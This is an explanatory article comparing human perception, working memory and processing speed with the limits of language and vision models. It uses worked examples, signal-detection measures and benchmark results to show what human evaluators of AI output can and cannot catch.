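# Human perceptual and working-memory limits compared with those of advanced AI systems

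## What is being compared, and the measures used

People can detect, keep in mind and relate only a limited amount of information at one time. AI systems have different limits. A large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can take in a whole book at once but may still get a detail in the middle wrong. The comparison matters most when a person has to judge an AI system's work. An *evaluator* is the person or system that judges another system's output. *Scalable oversight* is the common name for methods meant to let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided.

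Suppose an engineer asks an AI system whether an old footbridge can carry a heavier deck. The system answers that it can, and provides twelve pages of calculations with two drawings. The engineer has to decide whether the answer is right.

One possible fault in a bridge design is in a drawing, where a small symbol shows whether the end of a beam is fixed in place or free to slide. An engineer who cannot tell the two versions of the symbol apart will miss the fault, however carefully they study the drawing. Another possible fault is a mismatch between two pages. Page 2 gives the strength of the steel as 275 megapascals, but a formula on page 9 uses 355. Both numbers are legible, and a reader who checks each page by itself finds nothing wrong. To notice the mismatch, the engineer must remember the first number when they reach the second, or go back for it. They must then work out whether the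 mismatch changes the result. Leaving safety margins aside, the conclusion that the bridge will hold is still right if the greatest stress in the beam is 210 megapascals, which is below both figures, but wrong if the stress is 300.

The engineer therefore needs to detect the differences that matter, keep the parts in mind and relate them, and reach a sound verdict. Any one of these can fail while the others work, and each needs a different kind of help. For example, magnifying a drawing doesn't help the engineer connect page 2 with page 9 and notice that they don't match, and a sheet of notes is little help to someone who has never learned how steel fails.

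### Perception and memory in people

Perception is the process by which the senses and brain turn physical signals, such as light on the retina, into information about what is there. An observer's *discrimination* is the set of differences between inputs that the observer can detect. It varies between people looking at the same drawing, and each person's discrimination changes with distance, lighting and training.

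*Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (Finley, 2025) describes the usual division of human memory into three stores. *Sensory memory* is an unprocessed copy of what the senses take in, and most of it vanishes almost at once. The part a person attends to passes into *working memory*, a small store that keeps information active while the person uses it, such as the carried digit in a mental sum. Its capacity is commonly estimated at about four units. *Long-term memory* is the lasting store of facts, skills and past events, and it has no known practical limit. Some psychologists doubt that working memory is a separate store and regard it as whatever part of long-term memory is currently active, though they also accept that only a little can be active at once.

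Psychologists measure this capacity in *chunks*, groups of items that a person has learned to treat as one. In *What's in a Name?*, Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane (2016) give the example of the sixteen binary digits 0000011110010011. Someone who knows binary notation can rewrite them as 1939, which leaves four digits to remember, and someone who also knows some history can store those four digits as the start of the Second World War. Gobet and colleagues distinguish this deliberate chunking from automatic chunking, which happens without intention as a person gains experience, as when a chess player comes to see a familiar group of pieces as a single pattern. Writers often conflate the two. Automatic chunking probably matters more to an evaluator, because it separates an expert from a novice looking at the same page. An engineer sees a beam on two supports with a load in the middle where a novice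 sees a line, two triangles and an arrow, so the engineer has working memory left for other things.

*Interference* is the loss of accuracy that occurs when similar items in memory compete at retrieval. For example, an engineer who has just read five steel strengths may recall one correctly but attach it to the wrong beam.

### Tokens, weights and context in language models

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into *tokens*, the units that the model reads and writes. A token may be a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. It averages about three quarters of an English word, though this varies by model and language. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives about 3.5 English characters per token for its Claude models. At 500 words a page, the footbridge report has 6,000 words, or roughly 8,000 tokens.

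The *weights* of a model, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. They normally stay fixed while people use the model. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) contrasts the parametric memory that training stores in the weights with a dynamic memory that the user fills at the time of use. The weights are the nearest thing a model has to long-term memory. The likeness is loose, because processing the twelve pages leaves a model's weights unchanged, while a person who reads them may remember some of them next month.

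A language model's dynamic memory is its *context window*, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at one time. The window has to hold the user's text, any instructions and the model's own response. In the largest current models, it is a million tokens or more.

*Attention* is the operation by which a model weights the earlier tokens when it computes the next one. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) describes it in three steps. The model first scores every earlier position for its current position. It then applies a formula called softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, giving weights that sum to one. Last, it takes the weighted average of what the earlier positions contain. With three earlier positions and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the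 first position contributes two thirds of the average and the other two still contribute the rest. A model has many attention "heads", arranged in successive layers, and each does this calculation with its own scores. One head may draw mostly on the previous word while another draws on a number from seven pages back. Psychologists use "attention" for a person's focus on one thing at the expense of others, but in a language model it refers only to this calculation.

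Anthropic's *Context windows* describes a model's context window as its "working memory", and the comparison has some merit. The window has a limited capacity and holds the material for the current task, any of which can affect the model's next step. When the task ends, the contents are lost unless someone has saved them elsewhere.

In other respects the context window is more like external memory, meaning information stored outside the brain. Finley includes paper and computer files in this category and lists exactness and large capacity among its strengths. Text in a context window has these strengths too. Earlier turns of a conversation normally stay in it word for word, and Gong points out that the model can go back to any earlier item at every step, so nothing in the window is forgotten the way a person forgets.

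Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* that the N-back task, which psychologists often use to measure working memory, does not show that a model retains anything. In this task, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether the current letter matches the one N places earlier. The person cannot look back at the earlier letters, but a model has the whole list in its context. They prefer tasks in which the crucial item appears nowhere in the text. For example, a person who thinks of a number between one and ten and keeps it secret holds that number in working memory. When a model gets the same request and replies that it has chosen, its context contains the request and the reply but no number. If it has chosen a number, that number must be in its activations, the temporary values it computes for each token. Some models write out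 reasoning before they reply and could record the number there, but that amounts to writing the number down rather than holding it in working memory.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes the two by control. Human working memory selects, maintains and transforms its contents, while the standard context window is mainly "a passive, read-only buffer". "Read-only" slightly overstates the difference, because a model's own output joins the window and can restate or correct earlier content, and Anthropic offers a function that replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary. Both are still closer to adding and replacing notes than to transforming an idea in the mind.

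The desk comparison has another flaw. A person at a desk reads one passage at a time and has to keep what matters from page 2 in working memory or on paper until page 9, while each attention head in a model weights all the earlier tokens it can access in one operation. The model may still use those tokens incorrectly, and interference may cause errors in models as well as in people.

### The bit

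Comparing amounts of information across people and machines requires a unit that does not depend on what anybody has learned. The usual unit is the *bit*, which a guessing game can illustrate. One player picks a whole number from 1 to 8, and the other tries to find it with yes/no questions. "Is it above 4?" leaves four candidates, the next question leaves two, and the third identifies the number. Each answer that halves the possibilities supplies one bit, so choosing one number out of eight carries three bits. In general, a choice among n equally likely alternatives carries log₂ n bits, so doubling the number of alternatives adds one bit.

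When the alternatives are not equally likely, an outcome of probability p carries −log₂ p bits. An outcome with a probability of one half carries one bit, and an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries ten. The average over all the outcomes, each weighted by its probability, is the *entropy*:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If an AI system gets nine out of ten answers right, learning whether a particular answer is correct provides 0.47 bits of information on average. This is less than half of what a coin toss provides, because the result was fairly predictable. The same calculation measures how well a person or a model predicts text, because each new word or token carries fewer bits when the prediction is better.

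The number of chunks in a string can change while the number of bits stays the same. If all strings of sixteen binary digits are equally likely, the string that Gobet and colleagues use carries sixteen bits. Recoding it as a year reduces it from as many as sixteen chunks to one, but it still carries sixteen bits. Bits also don't measure importance. Two steel strengths may differ by the same number of bits as two page numbers, although only the strengths affect whether the bridge will stand.

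### Sensitivity and bias

The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of how well an evaluator judges. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 1% of the population. A doctor who tells every patient that they are healthy is right 99% of the time without showing any ability to diagnose. An evaluator who approves every answer from a system that is nearly always right would also score well.

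Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists adopted to study perception, measures the ability to discriminate between two kinds of case separately from any bias towards one response. Suppose that an evaluator judges 100 wrong and 100 right technical answers. Rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit, and rejecting a right answer counts as a false alarm. The theory assumes that each case produces a value on an internal scale, here how wrong the answer seems (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). The evaluator rejects the answer if that value exceeds a threshold, called the *criterion*. Wrong answers tend to score higher on this scale than right ones, but the two distributions overlap, which leads to mistakes.

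*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. It gives 0 for a proportion of 0.5, about 1 for 0.84 and about −1 for 0.16. An evaluator who rejects 84 of the 100 wrong answers and 16 of the 100 right ones therefore has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. A d′ of 0 means the evaluator cannot tell wrong answers from right ones.

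Now take a more suspicious evaluator with the rates that Stanislaw and Todorov use in their own illustration, a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085. This evaluator catches more of the wrong answers, about 93, but also throws out about 31 of the right ones. The calculation is 1.5 − (−0.5), and d′ is again 2. The two evaluators tell right from wrong equally well and differ only in where they set the criterion. A second measure, c, captures that difference:

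c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Bias is 0 for the first evaluator and −0.5 for the second, where a negative value indicates a leaning towards rejection. The share of correct verdicts depends on both sensitivity and bias, so it drops from 84% to about 81% even though sensitivity is the same for both evaluators.

Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is free of bias only if both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation, and they consider the second assumption especially doubtful. When evaluators give graded ratings instead of a yes or no, researchers can use the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. AUC runs from 0.5 at chance to 1 for perfect separation. A d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92 when both assumptions hold.

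If a right and a wrong answer differ only in details that the evaluator cannot discriminate, such as the two symbols in the bridge drawing, the evaluator will reject both equally often. The hit rate then equals the false-alarm rate, and d′ is 0 wherever the criterion lies.

All these measures also require someone to know the right answers. Robson and colleagues face the same problem with fingerprints, because nobody can be certain of a print's source in real casework. Researchers therefore build test sets from prints whose source they know. With AI systems, the requirement is hardest to meet in the cases of most interest, where no person could have worked out the answer independently.

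### Producing, verifying and comprehending

A person can produce a correct answer, verify it, or understand it. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051. Most people would have to try one divisor after another to *produce* the answer, 83 and 97. Anyone given the two numbers can multiply them and see that they fit. This is *verification*, which means establishing that an output is correct, with or without understanding why. The multiplication doesn't show how someone could have found the numbers.

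*Comprehension* is understanding why an output is correct well enough to explain it, predict its consequences and use it elsewhere. In this case, it only requires noticing that 8,051 is 90² − 7², a difference of two squares, and therefore equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Someone who sees this can explain the answer and also factor 9,991, which is 100² − 3², without trying any divisors.

Verification is much easier than production here, but this is not a general rule. For example, anyone can write the sentence "this program has no security flaws", but it may take months to establish that it is true. Software can also do the verification. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language, and can confirm a proof that no person has fully followed. Comprehension requires more than the feeling of having understood, since a fluent explanation can produce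 that feeling just as well when the answer is false.

An evaluator can reach a verdict without verifying or comprehending the answer. They might achieve a high d′ by noticing that wrong answers tend to be vaguer than right ones, without verifying any of them, and would lose that advantage as soon as a system produced wrong answers in precise language. In the footbridge case, an engineer verifies the conclusion by recalculating every stress from measurements of the bridge and finding them all below the strength of the steel. An engineer who can also explain which beam would give way first under an even heavier deck comprehends the conclusion as well.

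## What people and vision models can each detect in an image

To catch a wrong support symbol in the footbridge drawing, the engineer has to notice the symbol and tell it apart from the right one. People overlook many things that are large and sharp enough to see, so good eyesight isn't enough. Vision models, the AI systems that take images as input, overlook different things, and people and models can each detect some things that the other misses.

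### What people miss in plain sight

The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, in an area about as wide as a thumb at arm's length. Outside that area, vision is blurrier and neighbouring objects interfere with one another, which psychologists call *crowding*. A letter that a person can identify out of the corner of the eye when it stands alone becomes hard to identify when other letters are close to it. The Dutch vision researcher Herman Bouma reported in 1970 that a letter needs clear space around it of about half its distance from the centre of gaze, so a letter 10 degrees away becomes hard to read if another letter is less than about 5 degrees from it. Larger letters help little if the spacing between them stays the same. On a dense drawing, an engineer can read only the symbols close to where they are looking, even though the whole page seems visible at once.

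*Change blindness* is the failure to notice a difference between two views of a scene. In 1997, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark showed people two versions of a photograph in alternation, with a brief blank screen between them. Viewers often needed many alternations to find the difference, even when it was large. Without the blank screen they found it almost at once, because the change produced a flicker that drew their eyes to it. The blank hides that flicker, so the viewer has to remember one version while looking at the other, and people remember mainly the parts they paid attention to. An engineer who compares two revisions of a drawing side by side has the same difficulty. Software can subtract one revision from the other and highlight what remains, so the engineer doesn't have to remember either one.

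*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something unexpected while attending to something else. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* recounts the best-known demonstration, in which Simons and Chabris asked people to count the passes between basketball players in a video. Most viewers counted accurately, but many did not notice a person dressed as a gorilla walk through the scene.

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search stacks of CT images, which are X-ray cross-sections of the body, for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. In the last stack, they inserted a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't notice it, though eye tracking showed that most of those twenty had looked straight at it. None of the untrained people who did the same search noticed the gorilla.

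A difference of four out of 24 versus none is weak evidence that training protects people from inattentional blindness. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* cites a finding that skilled basketball players notice the gorilla in the video more often than novices do, but it also reports that expertise can make this blindness worse.

A gorilla is irrelevant to a diagnosis, so a radiologist who ignores one may simply be working efficiently. Other experiments used unexpected objects that were relevant to the task. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five papers on radiology, whose unexpected objects included a large breast mass. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which Pammer and colleagues showed people road scenes for 1.5 seconds and asked whether each was safe to drive in. Although people were looking for hazards, one in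 ten did not report a child running towards the road, and more than half missed an adult or child standing close by.

According to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, radiologists who notice one abnormality can become less likely to notice others in the same image. An evaluator who finds one error in an AI system's drawing therefore has reason to keep checking the drawing, looking for a different kind of error each time.

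### Patient race in medical scans

Vision models can pick up information that experts did not know an image contained. Radiologists widely believed it was almost impossible to tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested this belief by training standard image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They used nine datasets. Three were large collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients in total, and the others held chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of hands and necks. The researchers treated race as a social category rather than a biological one, and they studied only Asian, Black and White patients.

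On new patients from the same chest X-ray collection, the networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was still 0.96 to 0.98 when the researchers tested each network on a collection from a different hospital system. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

A network might predict race indirectly, by detecting something that is more common in one group than in another. Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race from several such factors without the images. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density 0.54 and the patients' diagnoses at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnosis and build together reached only 0.65. The networks also kept an AUC of about 0.95 after the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays to remove information about bone density. However, the AUC was lower, at 0.75, after training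 on data with an equal distribution of diseases. Disease patterns may therefore contribute more than the other tests suggest, although balancing a dataset usually also leaves fewer images to train on.

The networks could still detect the signal in images too degraded to be useful to people. AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels and was still better than chance at 4 by 4. It was 0.74 to 0.80 for images with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 for blurred ones. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. The researchers also applied a high-pass filter, which removes broad shapes and shading and leaves only fine texture. The networks still performed well on filtered images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays.

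*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three radiologists with over ten years' experience in chest imaging could judge patients' sex, age and race from chest X-rays. The 480 images were balanced across all three characteristics. The radiologists judged sex fairly well, age much less well, and race only slightly better than guessing. A simple classifier that used the internal features of a disease-detection model had an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients. The comparison favours the classifier because it had learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice at the task and might do better with training.

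That disease model was trained without being given the patients' race. It missed disease more often in Black, female and younger patients, and these gaps were wider than the radiologists'. One possible explanation is that the model uses race as a shortcut in diagnosis.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a model's features can contain information that doesn't affect its output. For example, if a program measures the height and width of rectangles, adding the two numbers gives a measure of size, and subtracting one from the other shows whether a rectangle is tall or wide. A program that reports only size makes no use of shape, even though it could calculate both from the same two features.

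Glocker and colleagues trained a new final layer to predict race from the features of several networks. The AUC was 0.78 to 0.80 with a disease model, depending on the racial group, and 0.77 to 0.79 with a network trained only on everyday photographs. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. Race is evidently so easy to extract from a chest X-ray that almost any set of features is enough, so the 0.78 in Yang's experiment is weak evidence of how the disease model reaches its diagnoses. Glocker's team found no strong evidence that disease models use race, but the models were worse at detecting pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in Black patients, even after the team corrected for differences in age and in how common the disease was.

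A later result further supports the shortcut explanation. MIT News (2024) reports that the models that predicted demographic traits most accurately also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This correlation across models doesn't establish that one causes the other.

Some of the information that models use to predict race from X-rays seems to come from how hospitals take and process the images. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that these settings affect a model's predictions of race and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias. Gichoya's team, however, saw little change when they trained networks on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital. Both findings can be right, because settings such as exposure and framing may vary between patients on the same machine. A setting that alters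 the whole image would also explain why a model can predict race from only one ninth of it. It is unclear how much of the models' ability to predict race these settings account for.

A radiologist who reviews a model's diagnosis can look for visible signs of disease but cannot see whether race influenced the result. It helps to compare the model's error rates across groups of patients whose correct diagnoses are known. Gichoya and colleagues recommend such audits and recommend recording self-reported race in medical datasets to make them possible.

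### Alterations too small to notice

Vision models can also respond strongly to differences that people barely register. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that they could change how a network classified a photograph by altering its pixels so slightly that the picture looked the same to people. Researchers call such an alteration an *adversarial perturbation*. In a well-known 2014 example from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 58% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern that looks like random noise, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

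Goodfellow's team explained this by the way that many small changes add up. Take a simple network that multiplies each of n pixel values x by a weight w and sums the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker who knows the weights can raise every pixel with a positive weight by a small amount ε and lower every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each change then moves the score in the same direction, for a total shift of ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). Suppose the image has 150,000 values on a scale from 0 to 1, every weight has a size of 0.01, and ε is 0.007, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The score shifts by 10.5. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift it by only about 0.03, because most of the changes would cancel out. Real networks are more complicated, but this explains why they can tolerate ordinary noise and still fail on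 a pattern calculated to cause an error.

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial perturbations, which many researchers regarded as a defect, often act on real patterns that help to predict what is in a photograph but that people don't use. For instance, they altered photographs of dogs until a network classified them as cats, and then labelled them "cat". A new network trained only on such apparently mislabelled images classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the faint patterns must have carried information about cats.

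People are slightly sensitive to these patterns too. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, whether or not the photograph contained one. People chose the version that the researchers had altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two brightness steps out of 255. The effect is far smaller than in networks, but it means that a difference people could not point to can shift their choices.

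### Where people still do better

The most capable general-purpose AI systems now match people on some visual tasks and fall far short on others. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested six of these systems on 55 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the six on each task in the table below. Scores are out of 100.

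| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with figures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Two-dimensional spatial reasoning | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Text reading | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Fine-grained discrimination | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

The human scores come from the benchmarks' own publications, so different people took different tests. Small differences, such as 98.1 against 98.0 for text reading, mean little. The gap in microscopy is too large to explain this way. All six systems scored between 14.1 and 23.8 on microscopy, while a specialist program reached 57.1. The microscopy score is averaged over classes, so a rare type of cell counts as much as a common one.

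Rasheed and colleagues observed that the systems could often find a cell nucleus in a tissue image and outline it correctly but then assign it to the wrong type. GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0 on a broader set of questions about medical images, where the human reference was 45.5, but a system with a good deal of medical knowledge can still fail to detect the small differences in shape that identify a disease.

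An AI system can also introduce errors when trying to make an image clearer. Rasheed's team had GPT-6 Astra direct an image-generating model to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley. The result looked convincing, but four pins had become five, pins had appeared on an empty lane, and the lane number had changed. An engineer who asks an AI system to sharpen a blurred drawing runs the same risk and should check important details against the original.

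### A benchmark of questions that are easy for people

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, looked specifically for questions that people find easy and models find hard. They collected images, wrote a short question about each one, and kept only the questions that passed five checks:

- The question is clear, including what to count and how to give the answer.
- Only one answer is correct.
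- The image alone provides the evidence for that answer.
- Three ordinary adults, working separately and within 60 seconds, all give the correct answer.
- Nobody can work out the answer from the wording without the image.

The test contains the 2,876 questions left after removing those that models already answered reliably. Of the eight models tested, GPT-6 Astra scored highest both overall, at 65.6%, and on counting, at 27.5%. These scores are generous, because each model had three attempts at every question and needed only one correct answer.

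The counting result is much lower than the 82.7 that the same model scored in the six-system comparison, mainly because of how Su's team chose the questions. Suppose a model answers 827 of 1,000 counting questions correctly. If researchers discard 760 of those 827 because models find them too easy, the model will have answered only 67 of the remaining 240 correctly, or 28%. The two studies also used different images, so this calculation shows only that question selection could produce a gap of this size.

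The benchmark also includes only questions that all three reviewers could answer, so Su and colleagues report no human average to compare with the 65.6%. They warn that the scores don't estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use. They don't say which models they used to remove easy questions or how many questions they removed. If those models included some of the eight they later tested, that could distort the ranking.

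The benchmark establishes that many simple questions of this kind still exist. One cartoon contains a jagged speech bubble with the made-up word "cirto". GPT-6 Astra answered "Grito", the Spanish word for a shout, on all three attempts, and the other three models in the example made the same mistake. They apparently replaced the letters in the image with a word that suited the context. This matters to an evaluator who uses a model to proofread a drawing, because the model may correct a wrong label without mentioning it. In another picture, zigzag stripes form the outline of a panda, and the four models answered cat, tiger or fox.

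A third example asks how many rings have exactly the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer is 106, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. This question would be hard to answer within the reviewers' 60-second limit, unless the arrangement of the rings makes them quick to count.

These scores come from models that were available in the autumn of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### Why models miscount

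People can tell at a glance, almost without error, how many objects are in a group if there are no more than about four. For larger groups, they either count one by one or estimate. Their estimates follow Weber's law: the typical error grows in proportion to the number of objects. A person who is typically off by 3 for 20 dots would typically be off by about 15 for 100.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Numerosity VLM*, tested seven openly available models on 10,800 artificial images with between 1 and 100 objects. They varied the objects' size, spacing, texture, shape and colour separately, because these can affect judgements of number. The models chose from a list of possible answers, and their accuracy ranged from 15.6% to 84.0%. Accuracy depended much more on the model than on how the objects looked. The researchers could also use a simple classifier to read the number of objects from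 the early stages of the models' image processing. They associate the differences in accuracy mainly with the language part of each model, which has to turn that information into an answer.

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, examined that last step in a small model they trained. It learned to count characters in text up to 99, but black stones in pictures of Go boards only up to 49. Its accuracy on the pictures was perfect up to 49 and fell to zero at 50, so it could not apply the higher numbers to pictures even though it used them correctly for text.

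The researchers then checked whether the model had failed to detect the extra stones. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal features whether each point on the board held a black stone, and added up the results. The total was correct up to 120 stones. When they masked the features of between one and five stones, the model's answer dropped by exactly that number, which indicates that the model uses these features to count. When asked whether a board with 50 to 99 stones had as many stones as a list had characters, the model was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the model had information about the quantity but failed when it had to express it as a number.

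Pang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model, though it also made some errors in detecting the stones. Go stones are easy to separate because they sit on a grid and never overlap. In a crowded photograph, a model may also fail at the earlier stage of detecting the objects.

Rasheed and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra counts objects more accurately when it uses software tools to point to each one and then counts the points. An evaluator can also check the points one at a time to see which objects the model missed or counted twice.

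### Accuracy and human-like errors

A model that matches human accuracy may still get different images wrong than people do. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) studied this with tasks based on Gestalt psychology, which describes how people group parts of a scene into wholes. One task was to recognise objects from filled silhouettes, without texture or inner detail. They compared the answers of 45 models with those of ten people from an earlier experiment.

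To compare errors, they used a measure called *error consistency*, written κ (kappa). It starts from how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong about the same image, and corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If a model and a person each recognise 80% of the silhouettes and their errors are unrelated, both should be right on 64% of the images and both wrong on 4%, for an expected agreement of 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A κ of 0 means that the model fails on the images people find hard no more often than expected by chance.

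Thirty-four of the 45 models recognised more silhouettes than the people did, but only four of those 34 were as consistent with people (measured by κ) as people were with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ. Among the seven openly available models that answer in text, every one that exceeded human accuracy had a lower κ than LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model that was less accurate than people. The paper's title overstates the general pattern, because across all 45 models, the more accurate ones tended to have a slightly higher κ (a correlation of 0.38).

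The results also depend on the task. Athreya and Malladi asked the models to pick the odd one out among three colours and, in a separate test, among three objects. DINOv2, the image model whose colour choices were closest to people's, was only average on objects. A model that groups colours as people do may therefore group objects differently.

An evaluator who double-checks only the images that look difficult to them will miss many of the errors of a model with a low κ, because those errors also occur on images that look easy. But a person and a model who fail on different images can catch more of each other's mistakes, if both examine every image and someone investigates each disagreement.

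## How fast people process information, and how well they predict text

An engineer who can see every symbol in the footbridge report still needs time to read it and check whether it is right. People do this kind of work slowly compared with the rate at which signals reach their senses, and language models can now write much faster than people can read.

### The estimate of 10 bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses gather about 10⁹, a hundred million times as many. They calculate the rate for behaviour from the number of different actions a person could take in a given time that would change the outcome of the task, and how likely each action is. When someone types, for example, their choice of key adds information because it changes the text, but pressing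 the same key slightly harder adds none.

An advanced typist copies about 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. English text carries only about 1 bit per character, so at 5 characters a word the rate is:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

A character of plain English text carries much less information than the 8 bits computers usually use to store it, so counting all 8 would overstate a typist's rate, at 80 bits a second. Eight bits can distinguish 256 equally likely characters, while a random choice among 26 letters and a space carries only 4.75 bits. Real text carries even less because it is predictable. The letter after "q" is nearly always "u", and most people could finish "informati" without seeing the rest. Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they copy random characters. In an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience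 news site, Meister reached the same figure of about 10 bits a second another way. A typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10.

Zheng and Meister collected estimates for many other activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
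| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects in drawings | 30–50 |

Blindfolded Rubik's cube solving helps to separate perception from movement, because solvers inspect the cube before they put on the blindfold and start turning. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits, and a record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds of inspection. Solvers spend about as long inspecting the cube as turning it. If slow fingers were the main limit, turning should take much longer than inspection.

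The highest rates in the table are the least certain. The speech figure includes much of the redundancy of language. The reading figure comes from eye movements and assumes that readers gain a full bit from every letter. In the drawing experiment, people saw 16 objects for half a second, and most could name two. Choosing two nouns from a vocabulary of 1,000 carries 20 bits, so the rate was 40 bits a second, but nobody knows whether people could keep that up. The rates in the table differ by a factor of ten, so "10 bits a second" is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate, though even 50 bits a second would be a tiny fraction of a billion.

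The figure of a billion comes from the eye. Each cone, a cell that detects light, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and an eye has about 6 million cones, for a total of 1.6 billion bits a second. That is the most the cones could transmit in bright, rapidly changing light, and everyday scenes use less. The optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, can carry at most 100 million bits a second. Using that figure instead, the gap is still about ten million to one.

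Nobody has a convincing explanation for the gap. The retina processes a million points at once, but people seem to do only one demanding mental task at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A shortage of neurons is probably not the reason. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, sorted photographs into 1,000 categories using 650,000 artificial neurons, and the same number of real neurons would fit into a few square millimetres of the brain's surface.

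### Objections to the estimate

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a much higher rate. Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski made this case in a 2025 commentary, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

Paradromics, a brain-computer interface company with a commercial interest in the question, estimated that posture carries about 465 bits of information a second. It assumed 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, sampled ten times a second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10). Like counting 8 bits a character, this calculation wrongly treats every possibility as equally likely, although a knee that is half bent now will be in nearly the same position a tenth of a second later. Sauerbrei's objection doesn't depend on this estimate,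 however.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes how a low rate of decisions can produce complex movement. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn. Practised movements, the spinal cord and the sense of touch then control the grip and the position of each finger. Zheng and Meister count only the decisions. Sauerbrei called their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. The objection therefore rules out 10 bits a second as a rate for the whole nervous system, but not for deliberate work, such as judging an AI system's answer.

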